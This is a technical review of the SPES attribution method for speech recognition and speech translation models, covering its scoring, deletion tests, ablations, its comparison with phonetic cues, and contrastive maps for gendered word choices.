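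$S$ drops only when a mask hides both $a$ and $b$, and then it drops by 1. Half of the masks that hide $a$ also hide $b$, so $a$ scores 0.5, and $b$ scores 0.5 by the same reasoning. A quarter of the masks that hide $c$ also hide both $a$ and $b$, so $c$ scores 0.25.

SPES thus finds both redundant cues, which plain gradients and hiding one cue at a time both miss. But $c$ gets a score of 0.25, although hiding it never changes anything. This score is the average damage from whatever else the masks hid at the same time, and every cell's score includes this background. The background depends on the masks. If they hid each cue with a probability of 0.7, $c$ would score 0.49, nearly as much as $a$ scored before. Therefore, only the ranking of the cells within a map is meaningful.

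For a masking probability $p$, the gap between $a$ and $c$ is $p - p^2$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Fucci and colleagues tested 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and also got their best results at 0.5. They suggest that masking few patches affects the recogniser too little, while masking most of them removes too much information.

If the word needs both cues, so that $S = a \times b$, all the scores shift upwards by the same amount, and the z-scores remove the shift:

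| Case | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The word needs both cues | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Either case, after conversion to z-scores | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

In this example, the finished map is the same whether or not the recogniser needs the /s/. Shapley values have the same limitation.

The scores above are averages over all possible masks, but a program can only use a sample of them. With 100 masks, about 50 hide $c$, and its score has a standard error of about 0.06. With 20,000 masks, the standard error is about 0.004, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of masks. Even 100 masks are enough to detect a gap of 0.25, but in a real spectrogram, hiding one patch among thousands usually changes the average impact far less. Suppose one patch raises it by 0.02. With 1,000 masks, the standard error is also about 0.02, which is too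 large to distinguish the patch from noise. With 20,000 masks, the patch scores about four standard errors above the background. This is only slightly higher than the highest-scoring of 3,000 irrelevant patches, which would reach about three and a half by chance.

### What the KL divergence counts

Many perturbation methods measure importance by the drop in the chosen token's probability. Fucci and colleagues give two reasons for using the whole distribution instead. First, a recogniser spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, whereas a classifier has a few classes. Second, recognisers often use beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts and may choose a token that was not the most probable at its step, so changes in the probabilities of other tokens can alter the transcript.

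The choice also changes what the map explains. Suppose that with the full recording the model gives "soap" a probability of 0.6 and "soup" 0.4. One mask changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, which gives a KL divergence of 0.19. Another mask leaves "soap" at 0.6 but lowers "soup" to 0.05 and raises "soak" to 0.35, which gives a KL divergence of 0.83. Part of a SPES map for "soap" may therefore show which sounds helped the model distinguish between the other candidates.

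The KL divergence is also never negative, so a noise that hindered recognition can score as highly as a sound that helped it. For example, if a mask covers a background noise and the probability of "soap" rises from 0.6 to 0.95 while that of "soup" falls by the same amount, the divergence is 0.56. The contrastive version of SPES in *The Unheard Alternative* uses a signed score instead.

On the deletion test, the KL divergence did clearly better than the drop in probability, with 92.54 against 87.44. A further reason may be that the drop cannot exceed 1. If the model is almost certain of a token, masks that lower its probability to 0.01 and 0.0001 cause drops of 0.99 and 0.9999, but KL divergences of about 4.6 and 9.2. With half of the spectrogram hidden, many masks may lower a token's probability to nearly zero, and the KL divergence still differs clearly between them.

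### The map over earlier tokens

To score the earlier tokens, SPES leaves the recording intact and makes 2,000 masks over the text. Each mask gives each earlier token a 0.4 probability of being hidden. SPES hides a token by setting the numbers that represent it inside the network to zero. The rest of the calculation is the same.

The token just before the one being explained gets the highest score on average, followed by the marker that starts every transcript. Some tokens depend on others further back. For 40.5 per cent of the closing brackets in the English transcripts, the highest-scoring token was between the start marker and the preceding token, and was most often the opening bracket. For question marks the figure was 29.1 per cent, and the token in between was most often "What" or "what". The translation models gave similar results. In German, the highest-scoring token was in between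 for 87.6 per cent of the closing brackets, and was usually the opening bracket. For the Spanish question mark, the token in between was most often the inverted question mark that opens the question.

Fucci and colleagues also noticed that some spectrogram maps had no clear centre. To measure this, they used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the z-scores, which is high when a few cells stand far above the rest. Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, full words generally had the most concentrated maps, while punctuation marks, the end-of-transcript marker and "years" had the most scattered ones. They conclude that the model predicts these scattered tokens mainly from the text, since punctuation follows grammar and "years" often follows a number.

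This is plausible, but a scattered map has other possible causes. The cue itself may be spread out. A speaker can signal a question by raising the pitch over several words, and the end of a sentence by slowing down and pausing. With "years", another possible cause is that SPES masks sound and text separately. If the model can get the word from either the sound or the preceding number, it always has one of them available while SPES hides the other, so neither map shows much. The scattered map could therefore come from a model that normally uses the sound of "years" but can do without it.

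The normalisation makes such maps harder to read, because a map with no strong cells consists largely of sampling noise, and the conversion to z-scores stretches that noise to the same spread as a real signal. Fucci and colleagues intend the joint rescaling to show the relative importance of sound and text, but the z-scores have already removed the difference in size between the two kinds of impact. The comparison then depends on how far the highest score in each map stands out. With ten earlier tokens, no z-score can exceed 3, whereas a sharp spectrogram map can reach much higher values. Suppose the strongest earlier token has a z-score of 3 and the lowest score in either map is −2. If the spectrogram map peaks at 12, the token's rescaled score is 5/14 = 0.36. If it peaks at 4, the score is 5/6 = 0.83, although hiding the token had the same effect. High text scores beside a scattered spectrogram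 map are therefore partly a product of the scaling.

Hiding sound and text together would catch redundancy between them. When Fucci and colleagues tried it, the deletion score on their validation recordings fell from about 94.5 to between 62.7 and 83.7, depending on how often they hid the tokens. They explain that there are few tokens, so the masks hide each one more often, which blurs the spectrogram map. That is a good reason to mask sound and text separately when the aim is a sharp spectrogram map. But the deletion test removes only sound, so it can't show whether the text map is right. With separate masks, the deletion score stayed between 94.42 and 94.50 as the probability of hiding a token changed from 0.1 to 0.9. The evidence for the text maps is that the brackets and question words look sensible, which shows only that the maps are plausible.

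### The deletion and size scores

The main test uses English recordings from MuST-C, a collection of TED talks, on which the recogniser has a WER of 10.8 per cent. Fucci and colleagues average the token maps of each sentence into one map and run the deletion test on it in steps of 5 per cent. The score is the area under the WER curve, so higher is better. Without the z-scores, a token with large KL divergences would dominate the average. Using z-scores raised the deletion score by an average of 2.57 points across 30 combinations of settings.

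The researchers also measure the size of each map. They calculate the share of cells above each threshold from 0 to 1 and take the area under that curve. A smaller area means a more compact map.

The table includes two baselines. One is single-cell masking, which hides individual cells instead of patches. The other is bubble noise, which the researchers updated with the KL divergence and a map over earlier tokens. The remaining rows show SPES with one component changed or with fewer masks.

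| Method | Masks | Deletion (higher is better) | Size (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPES | 20,000 | 92.54 | 29.71 |
| SPES with one division instead of three | 20,000 | 92.22 | 29.94 |
| SPES with the same number of patches for any duration | 20,000 | 92.37 | 30.45 |
| SPES with a fixed grid | 20,000 | 90.73 | 33.31 |
| SPES with the drop in token probability | 20,000 | 87.44 | 29.85 |
| Single-cell masking | 20,000 | 71.39 | 47.85 |
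| Bubble noise | 1,000 | 65.02 | 36.92 |
| SPES, usual patches | 1,000 | 75.22 | 39.54 |
| SPES, larger patches | 1,000 | 79.71 | 26.91 |

A deletion score of 92.54 is close to the maximum. If removing the first 5 per cent of the cells raised the WER to 100 per cent, the score would be about 97.8. The transcripts must therefore become mostly wrong within the first few steps.

The size scores are less informative than they look, because the area under this kind of curve is just the average score in the map. A size of 29.71 means that the average cell scores about 0.30, not that the recogniser needs 30 per cent of the spectrogram. Squaring every score would lower the size without changing the ranking of the cells or the deletion result. A map of symmetrical random noise, scaled from 0 to 1, would have a size of about 50, and the size for single-cell masking is not far from that.

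### Which parts of the method matter

The most interesting ablation (a version with one component changed) replaces the energy-shaped patches with a fixed grid. SPES beats single-cell masking by 21.15 points, and with a fixed grid it still leads by 19.34, so most of the gain comes from hiding neighbouring cells together. When a mask hides single cells at random, the neighbours of a missing cell can often supply the same information, which makes the cell's effect hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Shaping the patches to follow the energy adds the remaining 1.81 points and makes the maps more compact. Fucci and colleagues describe attention to the sound's structure as crucial for isolating the patterns that models use, but on these figures grouping the cells matters about ten times as much as the shape of the groups.

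Using three divisions instead of one adds 0.32 points, and adapting the number of patches to the duration adds 0.17. Fucci and colleagues report one number for each version, without repeated runs, so it is unclear whether differences this small would appear again with a new set of random masks.

Much of SPES's lead over bubble noise comes from the number of masks. With 20,000 masks for SPES and 1,000 for bubble noise, the lead is 27.52 points. With 1,000 masks each and the usual patches, it shrinks to 10.20 points, and the SPES maps are slightly less compact than the bubble maps. Larger patches, which leave about as many separate openings per second as the bubble method does, widen the lead to 14.69 points. The example of the three cues would suggest this, since larger patches have larger effects and need fewer masks.

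Fucci and colleagues used 1,000 masks for bubble noise because this takes about as long as SPES with 20,000. Comparing the methods at equal running time is relevant for a user with limited computing time. But the recogniser takes the same time to process any altered version of the sound, so the extra time must go into generating the bubbles and noise, and a more efficient program might change the result. They also tried only three bubble sizes, and the largest worked best, so still larger bubbles might have done better. For SPES, they compared 30 combinations of patch number, smoothing and masking probability, then tuned other settings separately. They did all the tuning on validation recordings, which is proper practice, but they chose the settings by the same deletion score that they report.

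### How far the deletion result reaches

The deletion test writes zeros into the spectrogram, as SPES does, whereas bubble noise computes its maps by adding noise. In Trinh and Mandel's 2020 evaluation, the test added noise, and the bubble method did best. Each method has therefore done well in a test that alters the spectrogram the same way it does. This can't explain SPES's lead over single-cell masking, which also writes zeros, but it could explain some of the 10 to 15 points by which SPES leads bubble noise. Later experiments have varied the replacement value directly.

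The comparison also lacks simple baselines. Ranking cells by loudness would have shown how much of the 92.54 comes from removing the strongest parts of the speech. On spoken digits, loudness accounted for almost half of a relevance map's effect. A random ranking would have given a point of comparison for the 71.39 from single-cell masking.

No gradient method was among the baselines either. Fucci and colleagues prefer masking because they cite work, mostly on other kinds of data, in which gradients were unstable and sensitive to noise. They do not test whether this holds for a speech recogniser. The results therefore show that SPES beats two other masking methods, but not how it compares with gradient saliency or integrated gradients.

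The deletion test averages the maps over tokens, so it can show that SPES finds the cells that matter for the transcript as a whole, but not that the map for "soap" shows the cells that matter for "soap". Swapping the maps of "wash" and "soap" would change neither the sentence map nor the deletion score. To check individual words, Fucci and colleagues used forced alignment to find where each word occurs and compared the average scores inside and outside that stretch. Scores were higher inside (p < 0.01), but with so many words even a small difference would be significant, and they do not report how large it was.

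They also compared the maps for "so" and "no", which differ only in their first consonant. The map for "so", averaged over 143 occurrences, had high scores above 4,000 Hz, where the energy of /s/ lies. The map for "no", averaged over 46, peaked near 300 Hz, where the murmur of /n/ lies. SPES might produce the same maps if it merely marked the loudest parts of each word, so this too is evidence only of plausibility. *Echoes of Phonetics* later extended the comparison to vowels, fricatives and plosives.

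For translation from English speech, the researchers measured quality with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, so a lower area is better. For translation into German, SPES scored 2.34, compared with 8.79 for single-cell masking and 10.85 for bubble noise. The methods rank in the same order as in speech recognition, and the test has the same limitations.

### Other models and the cost of a map

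Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, applied SPES to three more recognisers, with 125, 474 and 878 million parameters, on speeches from the European Parliament. The deletion scores for English were 91.3, 92.6 and 90.8, so the first result was not limited to one model or to TED talks, but both studies come from the same research group and use the same kind of network. The two larger models also transcribed Italian, and both scored 97.0. Without masking, their WER was about 22 per cent on Italian and about 11 per cent on English. A weaker recogniser may make errors sooner when sound is masked, so a higher deletion score in one language does not show that the maps are better in that language.

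Papi and colleagues also reduced the smallest model's maps to one value per frame, the highest at any frequency. When they then deleted whole frames, the deletion score fell from 91.3 to 52.9. They take this as a sign that the maps hold important detail in frequency. But part of the fall must come from the test itself, because deleting 5 per cent of the frames destroys a few moments completely and leaves the other words intact, while deleting 5 per cent of the cells can damage every word in the sentence. If the WER rose linearly as frames were deleted, the area under the curve would be about 55.

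The maps are slow to compute. For the smallest model, explaining 1,130 English recordings, which average just under ten seconds each, took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 86 seconds per recording. Transcribing the whole set took about two and a half minutes, or 0.13 seconds per recording. The 27 hours may include a second set of maps, which Papi and colleagues computed for the encoder's output, so SPES alone could take less time. For the two larger models, the explanations took three to four days and six to eight days, depending on the language.

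Computing time grows with the square of the recording's duration, so a 30-second recording would take nine times as long as a 10-second one, or about 13 minutes on the smallest model.

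## Acoustic cues that the maps pick out in vowels and consonants

The first SPES study compared its maps with phonetics for only one pair of words, "so" and "no". *Echoes of Phonetics*, by the same research group, extended the comparison to 25 English speech sounds (eleven vowels, eight fricatives and six plosives) to find out whether a modern recogniser relies on the acoustic cues that people use. The results fit the phonetics textbooks well, but most would look much the same if the maps simply followed the loudest parts of the speech.

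### Time coverage and spectral match

The recogniser has 113 million parameters. Its encoder is a Conformer, a network that combines convolution with attention, and its decoder is autoregressive. The researchers ran it on 3,150 TIMIT recordings of 450 sentences, each read by seven speakers, and its word error rate was 6.69 per cent. They kept only the 2,191 recordings that it transcribed without error, so that they could match every transcribed word to TIMIT's hand-marked timings.

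They then computed SPES maps with the usual 20,000 masks. For words with several tokens, they gave each cell its highest score across the token maps. Finally, they kept only the top 3 per cent of cells in each map, a share they chose by looking at the maps.

Time coverage is the percentage of frames in a speech sound that contain at least one of these top cells. If a vowel lasts twelve frames and nine of them contain a top cell, its time coverage is 75 per cent. Spectral match is the percentage of occurrences in which a characteristic frequency of the sound falls on a top cell. With $B_{t,f} = 1$ for top cells and 0 for all others,

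$$\text{TC} = \frac{100}{|\varphi|} \sum_{t \in \varphi} \max_f B_{t,f}, \qquad \text{SM} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} B_{t_n, f_n},$$

where $\varphi$ is the set of frames in one occurrence of the sound, $N$ is the number of occurrences, and $t_n$ and $f_n$ are the time and frequency of the cue in occurrence $n$.

For vowels, the characteristic frequencies are the first four formants (F1 to F4) at the midpoint. For fricatives, the characteristic frequency is the band with the highest value at the midpoint. For plosives, it is the band with the highest value in the first two frames of the release, which span 35 milliseconds.

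### Vowels

Time coverage for vowels is close to 100 per cent, varies little, and is higher than the average for whole words. The researchers point out that vowels also carry information about their neighbours, because the formants bend towards the adjacent consonants.

The spectral match differs greatly between formants. Each cell of the table gives the percentage for men, then for women, rounded to whole numbers.

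| Vowel | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /ɑ/ as in "cot" | 95 / 86 | 92 / 89 | 44 / 44 | 24 / 22 |
| /æ/ "cat" | 97 / 88 | 97 / 91 | 60 / 68 | 27 / 26 |
| /ʌ/ "cut" | 87 / 76 | 90 / 89 | 36 / 37 | 31 / 36 |
| /ɛ/ "bet" | 90 / 79 | 93 / 88 | 67 / 66 | 29 / 30 |
| /ə/ "about" | 70 / 60 | 77 / 70 | 31 / 33 | 25 / 28 |
| /ʊ/ "book" | 75 / 74 | 75 / 64 | 35 / 35 | 29 / 28 |
| /ɪ/ "bit" | 65 / 56 | 79 / 75 | 59 / 60 | 36 / 39 |
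| /ɨ/ "roses" (second vowel) | 54 / 52 | 70 / 62 | 43 / 41 | 26 / 24 |
| /i/ "beet" | 43 / 36 | 61 / 54 | 52 / 58 | 43 / 37 |
| /ʉ/ "toot" | 56 / 52 | 53 / 57 | 51 / 48 | 30 / 34 |
| /u/ "boot" | 55 / 54 | 55 / 57 | 33 / 29 | 18 / 18 |
| Average | 71 / 65 | 74 / 72 | 47 / 47 | 29 / 29 |

(The paper's running text swaps men and women when it quotes the averages for vowels. The table agrees with its conclusion that the match is higher for men.)

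People identify vowels mainly by the first two formants, which also have the highest average match here. The researchers conclude that the recogniser relies most on F1 and F2. That holds for open vowels such as /ɑ/ and /æ/, but not for /i/, where F3 matches more often than F1 for both sexes. The match for F1 and F2 generally falls as the mouth closes. The researchers do not know exactly why, but they suggest that the low F1 of close vowels shifts the highest scores towards the pitch of the voice. *Chapter 6 Spectrograms*, from an online guide to speech analysis, warns that pitch and F1 are hard to tell apart in such vowels even by eye.

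The researchers also conclude that the recogniser captures men's vowels more effectively than women's. Before rounding, the gap between the averages is 6.6 points for F1 but only 1.3 for F2. Errors in measuring the formants may account for part of the gap but can hardly be the main reason. The study measured formants with Praat, a standard phonetics program. According to *Individual differences in vocal size exaggeration*, Praat's usual method becomes imprecise for low formants in high-pitched voices and can't detect an F1 below the pitch. These errors should affect close vowels most, yet the gap for /u/ is only 0.8 points, and the largest gaps are for /ɛ/ and /ʌ/, at more than 11 points each.

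The bias that Chen, Whalen and Shadle describe in *F0-induced formant measurement errors result in biased variabilities* fits better. This kind of formant measurement tends towards the nearest harmonic, a multiple of the voice's pitch, especially for high voices. If a woman speaks at 200 Hz, her harmonics include 600 and 800 Hz, so a true F1 of 700 Hz can be measured up to 100 Hz too low or too high. For a man speaking at 100 Hz, no formant is more than 50 Hz from a harmonic. A wrong measurement can fall outside the map's top cells even if the map is right.

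### Fricatives and plosives

Sibilants, which are hissing fricatives such as /s/ and the /ʃ/ in "ship", have higher time coverage than the average word, while most other fricatives have lower coverage. Sibilants also have a much higher spectral match, as the table shows in percentages rounded to whole numbers.

| Fricative | Men | Women | Plosive | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /s/ | 49 | 55 | /p/ | 22 | 22 |
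| /z/ | 52 | 57 | /b/ | 48 | 49 |
| /ʃ/ "ship" | 76 | 75 | /t/ | 73 | 79 |
| /ʒ/ "measure" | 64 | 67 | /d/ | 61 | 66 |
| /f/ | 20 | 8 | /k/ | 70 | 73 |
| /v/ | 13 | 9 | /g/ | 70 | 78 |
| /θ/ "thin" | 23 | 18 | | | |
| /ð/ "this" | 29 | 29 | | | |

The four sibilants average 60 per cent for men and 63 per cent for women, compared with 21 and 16 per cent for the other four fricatives. The top cells often lie between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz for /ʃ/ and /ʒ/ and above 4,000 Hz for /s/ and /z/, where the noise of each pair is strongest. These cells are somewhat higher for women, as expected from their shorter vocal tracts. Consonants in general do not match more often for men, and most plosives match more often for women.

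The low figures for /f/, /v/ and /θ/ are hard to interpret because the data fit two explanations. These sounds have flat spectra, so several bands have almost the same energy, and which one is highest in a single frame is largely chance. The recogniser could therefore use the noise of an /f/ as a whole and still get a low match. *Echoes of Phonetics* suggests instead that the recogniser uses other cues to compensate when a sound has no clear spectral peak.

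For plosives, the researchers measured time coverage separately for the closure and the release. Median coverage of the release is 100 per cent for both voiced and voiceless plosives, and coverage of the closure tends to be lower. They explain that the closure is often silent and gives a listener less information. SPES fills a masked closure with sound, so if that rarely lowers the recogniser's confidence, the silence may indeed matter less. Full coverage of the release is weaker evidence than it seems, because an SPES patch can be five frames wide and a single one among the top cells can cover a short release completely.

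The /p/ has the lowest match of any plosive, at 22 per cent, although the top cells for /p/ and /b/ are concentrated below 1,000 Hz, as phonetics predicts for sounds made with the lips. Perhaps the maps highlight the start of the following vowel rather than the burst. According to *Chapter 6 Spectrograms*, the second formant starts at about 700 Hz after a lip consonant. The researchers did not measure these starting frequencies and list this as a limitation of the study.

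### What a match rate should be compared with

A spectral match of 71 per cent means little without the rate that an uninformative map would reach. The study doesn't report that rate, but a rough estimate is possible. TIMIT recordings last 3.1 seconds on average, so a map has about 310 × 80 = 24,800 cells, and the top 3 per cent are 744 cells. If all of them fall within a word that lasts 300 milliseconds, or 30 frames, each frame has about 25 top cells among its 80 bands, and a band picked at random would match 31 per cent of the time.

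The average for F4 is 29 per cent, so in this example the fourth formant does no better than chance, while F1 and F2 clearly do better. The chance level would be lower if some top cells fell outside the word. For the same word in a five-second recording, it would be 50 per cent, because 3 per cent of a larger map is more cells. The chance level is also higher for shorter words. This could be why /ð/, which often occurs in short words such as "the" and "that", has the highest match and coverage of the non-sibilant fricatives.

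Time coverage has a high chance level too. If the top 3 per cent of cells were scattered at random over the whole recording, 91 per cent of the frames would contain at least one, since $1 - 0.97^{80} = 0.91$. Real top cells cluster, so the true figure is lower. The average coverage of whole words, which the researchers use as a reference, is therefore a better baseline than zero.

F4 could also serve as the chance level, but only roughly. It is a weak, high-frequency resonance, and most of the energy in speech is at lower frequencies. A map that marked the same low and middle frequencies for every vowel would therefore match F1 and F2 more often than F4 without tracking any particular vowel. Comparing the maps for /ɑ/ with the formants of /i/ would be an easy check. If the match barely fell, the maps would not be tracking individual vowels.

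Loudness is a more serious alternative explanation. Formants are by definition bands of high energy, and F1 and F2 are usually stronger than F3 and F4. Sibilants are louder than other fricatives, and releases are louder than closures. The measure for consonants itself depends on loudness, because it defines the characteristic frequency as the band with the highest value. A program that marked that band in every frame would score 100 per cent for all fourteen consonants without running the recogniser.

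The shape of the SPES patches adds to the problem, because their borders tend to follow the formants before the recogniser has processed any masks. If any part of a formant affects the output, SPES attributes the effect to the whole patch. Repeating the phoneme analysis with the fixed grid that Fucci and colleagues tried earlier would show how much of the match comes from the patch shapes.

Some results do not fit a map of loudness alone. F1 is normally the strongest part of an /i/, yet the maps match it in only 43 per cent of cases for men and 36 per cent for women. This evidence is not conclusive either, because the recogniser receives normalised spectrograms, which may reduce the advantage of low frequencies. *Echoes of Phonetics* also cites studies of convolutional filters in older recognisers, which responded most strongly around the pitch and the first two formants. The recognisers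 learned these filters during training, and the filters do not depend on SPES patches, so they are independent support for the idea that recognisers use formants.

The maps' agreement with phonetics shows that they are plausible explanations of the recogniser's behaviour. The evidence that they are faithful comes from the earlier deletion test, which did not examine individual sounds. A direct test would mask the highest-scoring cells in a vowel and, separately, the same number of equally loud cells elsewhere in the word. If masking the highest-scoring cells made the recogniser get the word wrong more often, the maps would reflect more than loudness.

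The choice of recordings limits the conclusions further. The researchers had a good reason to exclude the 959 recordings with errors, since a wrong word in the transcript has no matching sounds in TIMIT. But people often want an explanation when a recogniser has made a mistake, and the study doesn't show whether the maps still follow the formants when the recogniser writes "soup" for "soap". The study also covers only one model and American English read aloud. The researchers expect similar results elsewhere because most recognisers have a similar design, but they have not tested this.

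### How fine a spectrogram map can be

Fucci and colleagues, in their paper on acoustic features, argue that the input representation determines which dimensions of sound an explanation can include, such as time and frequency, and how finely it can divide them. The phoneme study follows their advice to score small units and then group them into speech sounds, but even the smallest units of a spectrogram are fairly coarse.

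A spectrogram can't be precise in time and frequency at once. Praat's *Intro 3.2. Configuring the spectrogram* gives the width of the line that a pure tone leaves in a spectrogram. For a common window shape, it is

$$\text{bandwidth} \approx \frac{1.3}{\text{window length}} .$$

A 5-millisecond window has a frequency resolution of 260 Hz, so it blurs neighbouring frequencies but keeps short events apart. A 30-millisecond window, with a resolution of 43 Hz, separates the harmonics of a voice but smears a burst over time. The recogniser's 25-millisecond window has a resolution of about 52 Hz, so its spectrogram is close to that of the 30-millisecond window. Moving the window in 10-millisecond steps produces more frames, but each one still mixes 25 milliseconds of sound.

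The mel scale then groups higher frequencies into wider bands. With 80 bands up to 8,000 Hz, the centres of neighbouring bands are about 37 Hz apart near 500 Hz and about 145 Hz apart near 4,000 Hz. The window is therefore the main limit on detail below roughly 1,000 Hz, and the width of the bands is the main limit above that. An attribution map could show which side of a vowel's first formant mattered, but it could not separate two noise peaks 100 Hz apart in an /s/.

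SPES patches are coarser still. A patch of five frames by four bands spans 65 milliseconds and has a bandwidth of roughly 150 Hz near 500 Hz, or 580 Hz near 4,000 Hz. Using three different divisions recovers some detail where the patches overlap. The recogniser also cuts the number of time steps by a factor of four, to one every 40 milliseconds, before its encoder.

These limits matter most for plosives. A burst may last only about 10 milliseconds, so a frame at the start of a release can contain the end of the closure, the whole burst and some of the breath or vowel that follows. A high score for that frame does not show which of these the recogniser used. Vowels are less affected, since their formants stay fairly steady over several frames.

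### The place of a cue and its acoustic property

Even a very fine map would show only where a cue is. The sound there has several properties, including loudness, pitch and duration, and any of them could have influenced the output. The vowels of "ship" and "sheep" differ in duration as well as in their formants. If a map covers the whole vowel of "sheep", the recogniser may have used the formants, the duration or both. Similarly, /p/ and /b/ differ largely in the delay between the release and the start of voicing. The top cells for the two consonants are distributed similarly over frequency, and this distribution contains no information about the delay.

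Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025), in *Beyond Saliency*, tried to add the missing information to maps for emotion recognition. They trained a network that recognised six emotions in acted sentences with 63 per cent accuracy, and computed maps with occlusion and a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. They then selected the five highest-scoring 0.15-second windows in each clip and measured loudness, pitch and four other properties of the voice.

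The windows selected by the propagation method had an average loudness of 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness) for anger and 0.19 for sadness. Because people speak louder when they are angry, almost any choice of windows would show a difference, so the researchers also compared the selected windows with the whole clip. For anger, the windows were 0.43 sones louder than the clip, as expected. Their pitch was 2.55 semitones lower, even though vocal research predicts a high pitch for anger. The researchers still describe the results as generally in line with expectations.

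They also compared the selected windows with random ones of the same length, a control that the phoneme study lacks. However, they report the result only for small irregularities in pitch, and only for anger and sadness. Some of their measurements also look doubtful. The average pitch in the windows for sadness corresponds to about 34 Hz, far below a normal speaking voice, so the average probably includes many windows without voicing.

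Better measurements would still describe only the sound in the window, not which of its properties affect the network's output. An angry voice is often louder, higher and harsher at once, and the network may use only one of these properties. To find out which, researchers have to change one property while keeping the others fixed.

Pastor and colleagues altered the speed and pitch of whole recordings of spoken commands. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", speeding up the recording lowered the classifier's probability for the correct action by 0.19 on average, while slowing it down lowered it by 0.04 and changing the pitch by at most 0.01. Most of the effect of speeding up came from strong compression, to between 55 and 70 per cent of the original length. To find out where in a recording a property matters, researchers could alter it only where the map has high scores. If shortening the vowel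 of "sheep" without moving its formants made a recogniser output "ship", vowel duration would have been the deciding cue.

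## Contrastive maps: why one word and not another

An ordinary attribution map for "soap" marks every sound the recogniser needs to write the word, including the /s/, the vowel and perhaps the /p/. Someone who wants to know why it wrote "soap" and not "soup" needs only the vowel, because the consonants support both words equally.

*The Unheard Alternative* adapts SPES to this kind of question. The masking procedure stays the same, but a patch now scores highly if hiding it shifts the model from the word it chose, the target, towards a rival word that the user names. The researchers tested the method only on speech translation, where a model turns English speech directly into text in another language, so they have no results for speech recognition.

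### Word probabilities from tokens

The comparison needs a probability for each whole word, but the model outputs tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens can mislead when one word is the beginning of another. In one recording, a woman describes herself as "the classic Asian student". The model translates "student" into Italian as "studentessa", the feminine form, using the tokens "studente" and "ssa", whose probabilities multiply to 0.899. The masculine form is the single token "studente", with a probability of 0.908. The masculine looks more probable, although the model wrote the feminine, because 0.908 is the combined probability of all words that start with "studente", including "studentessa".

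The researchers use a correction that Pimentel and Meister published in 2024. For a word $w$ with tokens $w_0, \dots, w_{n-1}$,

$$p(w) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} p(w_i) \cdot \frac{b_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{before}}},$$

where $b_{\text{after}}$ is the probability that a new word or punctuation mark follows $w$, and $b_{\text{before}}$ is the probability that a new word starts where $w$ does. After "studente" the model almost always continues with "ssa", so $b_{\text{after}}$ is tiny and the probability of the masculine form falls to 0.004.

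The correction changed which of the two forms ranked higher in fewer than ten cases, and on average the corrected maps were no better at changing a word's gender than maps from the simple product. The correction is mainly useful for explaining one of those few words.

### Three ways to score a mask

Let $p(t)$ and $p(f)$ be the probabilities of the target and the rival (the paper calls it the foil) with the full recording, and $\tilde p(t)$ and $\tilde p(f)$ their probabilities under a mask. The base score ignores the rival:

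$$S_B = p(t) - \tilde p(t).$$

The difference score, which is common in work on text models, subtracts the rival's drop from the target's:

$$S_{CD} = \bigl(p(t) - \tilde p(t)\bigr) - \bigl(p(f) - \tilde p(f)\bigr).$$

The relative score compares the target's share $s$ of the two words' combined probability before and after masking:

$$s = \frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(f)}, \qquad S_{CR} = s - \tilde s,$$

where $\tilde s$ is the same share under the mask.

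In an invented example, a recogniser gives "soap" a probability of 0.90 and "soup" 0.01. Hiding region A, which contains the /s/, lowers these to 0.30 and 0.003. Both words lose about two thirds of their probability, so the ratio between them stays about the same. Hiding region B, which contains the vowel, lowers "soap" to 0.60 and raises "soup" to 0.30.

| | Hide region A (the /s/) | Hide region B (the vowel) |
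|---|---|---|
| "soap", "soup" under the mask | 0.30, 0.003 | 0.60, 0.30 |
| Base score | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Difference score | 0.593 | 0.590 |
| Relative score | −0.001 | 0.322 |

The base score is twice as high for the /s/ as for the vowel. The difference score is the same for both, although only the vowel affects the choice between the two words. The relative score is practically zero for the /s/ and clearly positive for the vowel.

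According to *The Unheard Alternative*, the difference score becomes nearly identical to the base score when the model strongly prefers the target. This is true only if the rival also stays improbable under the mask, as it does for region A but not for region B. In practice, the rival probably often stays improbable, because a mask that hides half of the spectrogram can spread the lost probability over many other words and leave little for the rival.

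The relative score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can be high even when both are tiny. If a mask lowers "soap" to 0.0002 and "soup" to 0.0004, the relative score is 0.66, twice the score of the vowel, even though the recogniser would write neither word. The score also changes little while the target is far ahead. A mask that cuts the target's lead from 10,000:1 to 100:1 scores just 0.01.

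### Coverage and flip rate

To test the method, the researchers needed pairs of words that a model must choose between, which grammatical gender provides. "I am curious" is the same for every English speaker, but an Italian translation must use either "curiosa" (feminine) or "curioso" (masculine). The speaker's voice is the only evidence in such a sentence for which form to use. MuST-SHE, a collection of TED talk excerpts, lists both forms for each such word, along with the speaker's gender.

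The main test used an autoregressive model with 72 million parameters for English-to-French translation. Difference maps correlated at 0.93 with the ordinary maps from the base score, while relative maps correlated at 0.33. Across the other languages and models, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.94 for difference maps and 0.29 to 0.43 for relative maps. The difference score therefore adds very little to an ordinary map. A low correlation doesn't show that the relative maps are right, though, since a map of random noise would have a correlation near zero.

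The evidence for the relative maps comes from a modified deletion test. As usual, the program removes the highest-scored cells first, but the researchers look for a change of gender instead of counting errors. A damaged recording can also lead the model to output a synonym or something unrelated, so they use two measures. If $n_t$ of $N$ words still appear in their original form after deletion and $n_f$ appear in the rival form,

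$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_t + n_f}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{n_f}{n_t + n_f}.$$

Suppose that, of 100 feminine words, 12 are still feminine after deletion, 28 have become masculine and 60 have disappeared from the translation. Coverage is 40 per cent and the flip rate is 70 per cent (28 of the 40 that remain), although only 28 of the original 100 words changed gender. A contrastive map should score well on both measures, because hiding the right cells changes a word's gender without changing the rest of the word.

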